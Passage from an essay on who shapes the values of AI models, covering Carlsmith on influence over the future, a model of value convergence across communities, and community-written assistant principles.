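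Carlsmith, a philosopher listed as an author of Anthropic's constitution, takes this comparison seriously in an essay on AI and control over the future. He finds Lewis's argument careless in places and does not share his confidence in an objective moral law. But he thinks it worryingly plausible, though far from certain, that people alive now could gain lasting influence over the values that guide the future. Even a worldwide democratic process would not remove the problem, because the participants would be few compared with everyone their choice affected. Developers cannot avoid the problem by declining to choose either, because an AI system will have some values regardless, and those it gets by neglect may be worse.

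Communities also become more alike when the developer chooses a neutral position. In another extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. Suppose two communities with no contact have best positions at +1 and −1, and the developer chooses 0, halfway between them. If the assistant gives equal weight to its user's values and the developer's, and the other settings are those of the worst row in the table, the communities end up at about +0.29 and −0.29. Each has lost most of what made it different, although the developer favoured neither. A weaker pull would leave them further apart, but any constant pull towards a common point makes them more alike.

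One way to share the choice is to let the public help write a model's principles, as a 2024 project called Collective Constitutional AI did. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as before on standard tests. A company could go further and let each community write the principles for the assistants its members use, which would preserve more variety than one document for everybody.

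Letting a community write its assistant's principles would shift the dispute about authority to within the village. If the elders wrote them, they might well want an assistant that told youngest daughters to stay, and a daughter who asked it for advice would get the elders' view again. A community's principles could reasonably determine what her assistant initially assumes about her obligations and which texts it quotes. But she should still be able to ask what people elsewhere think of the custom and get an honest answer without the elders' permission.
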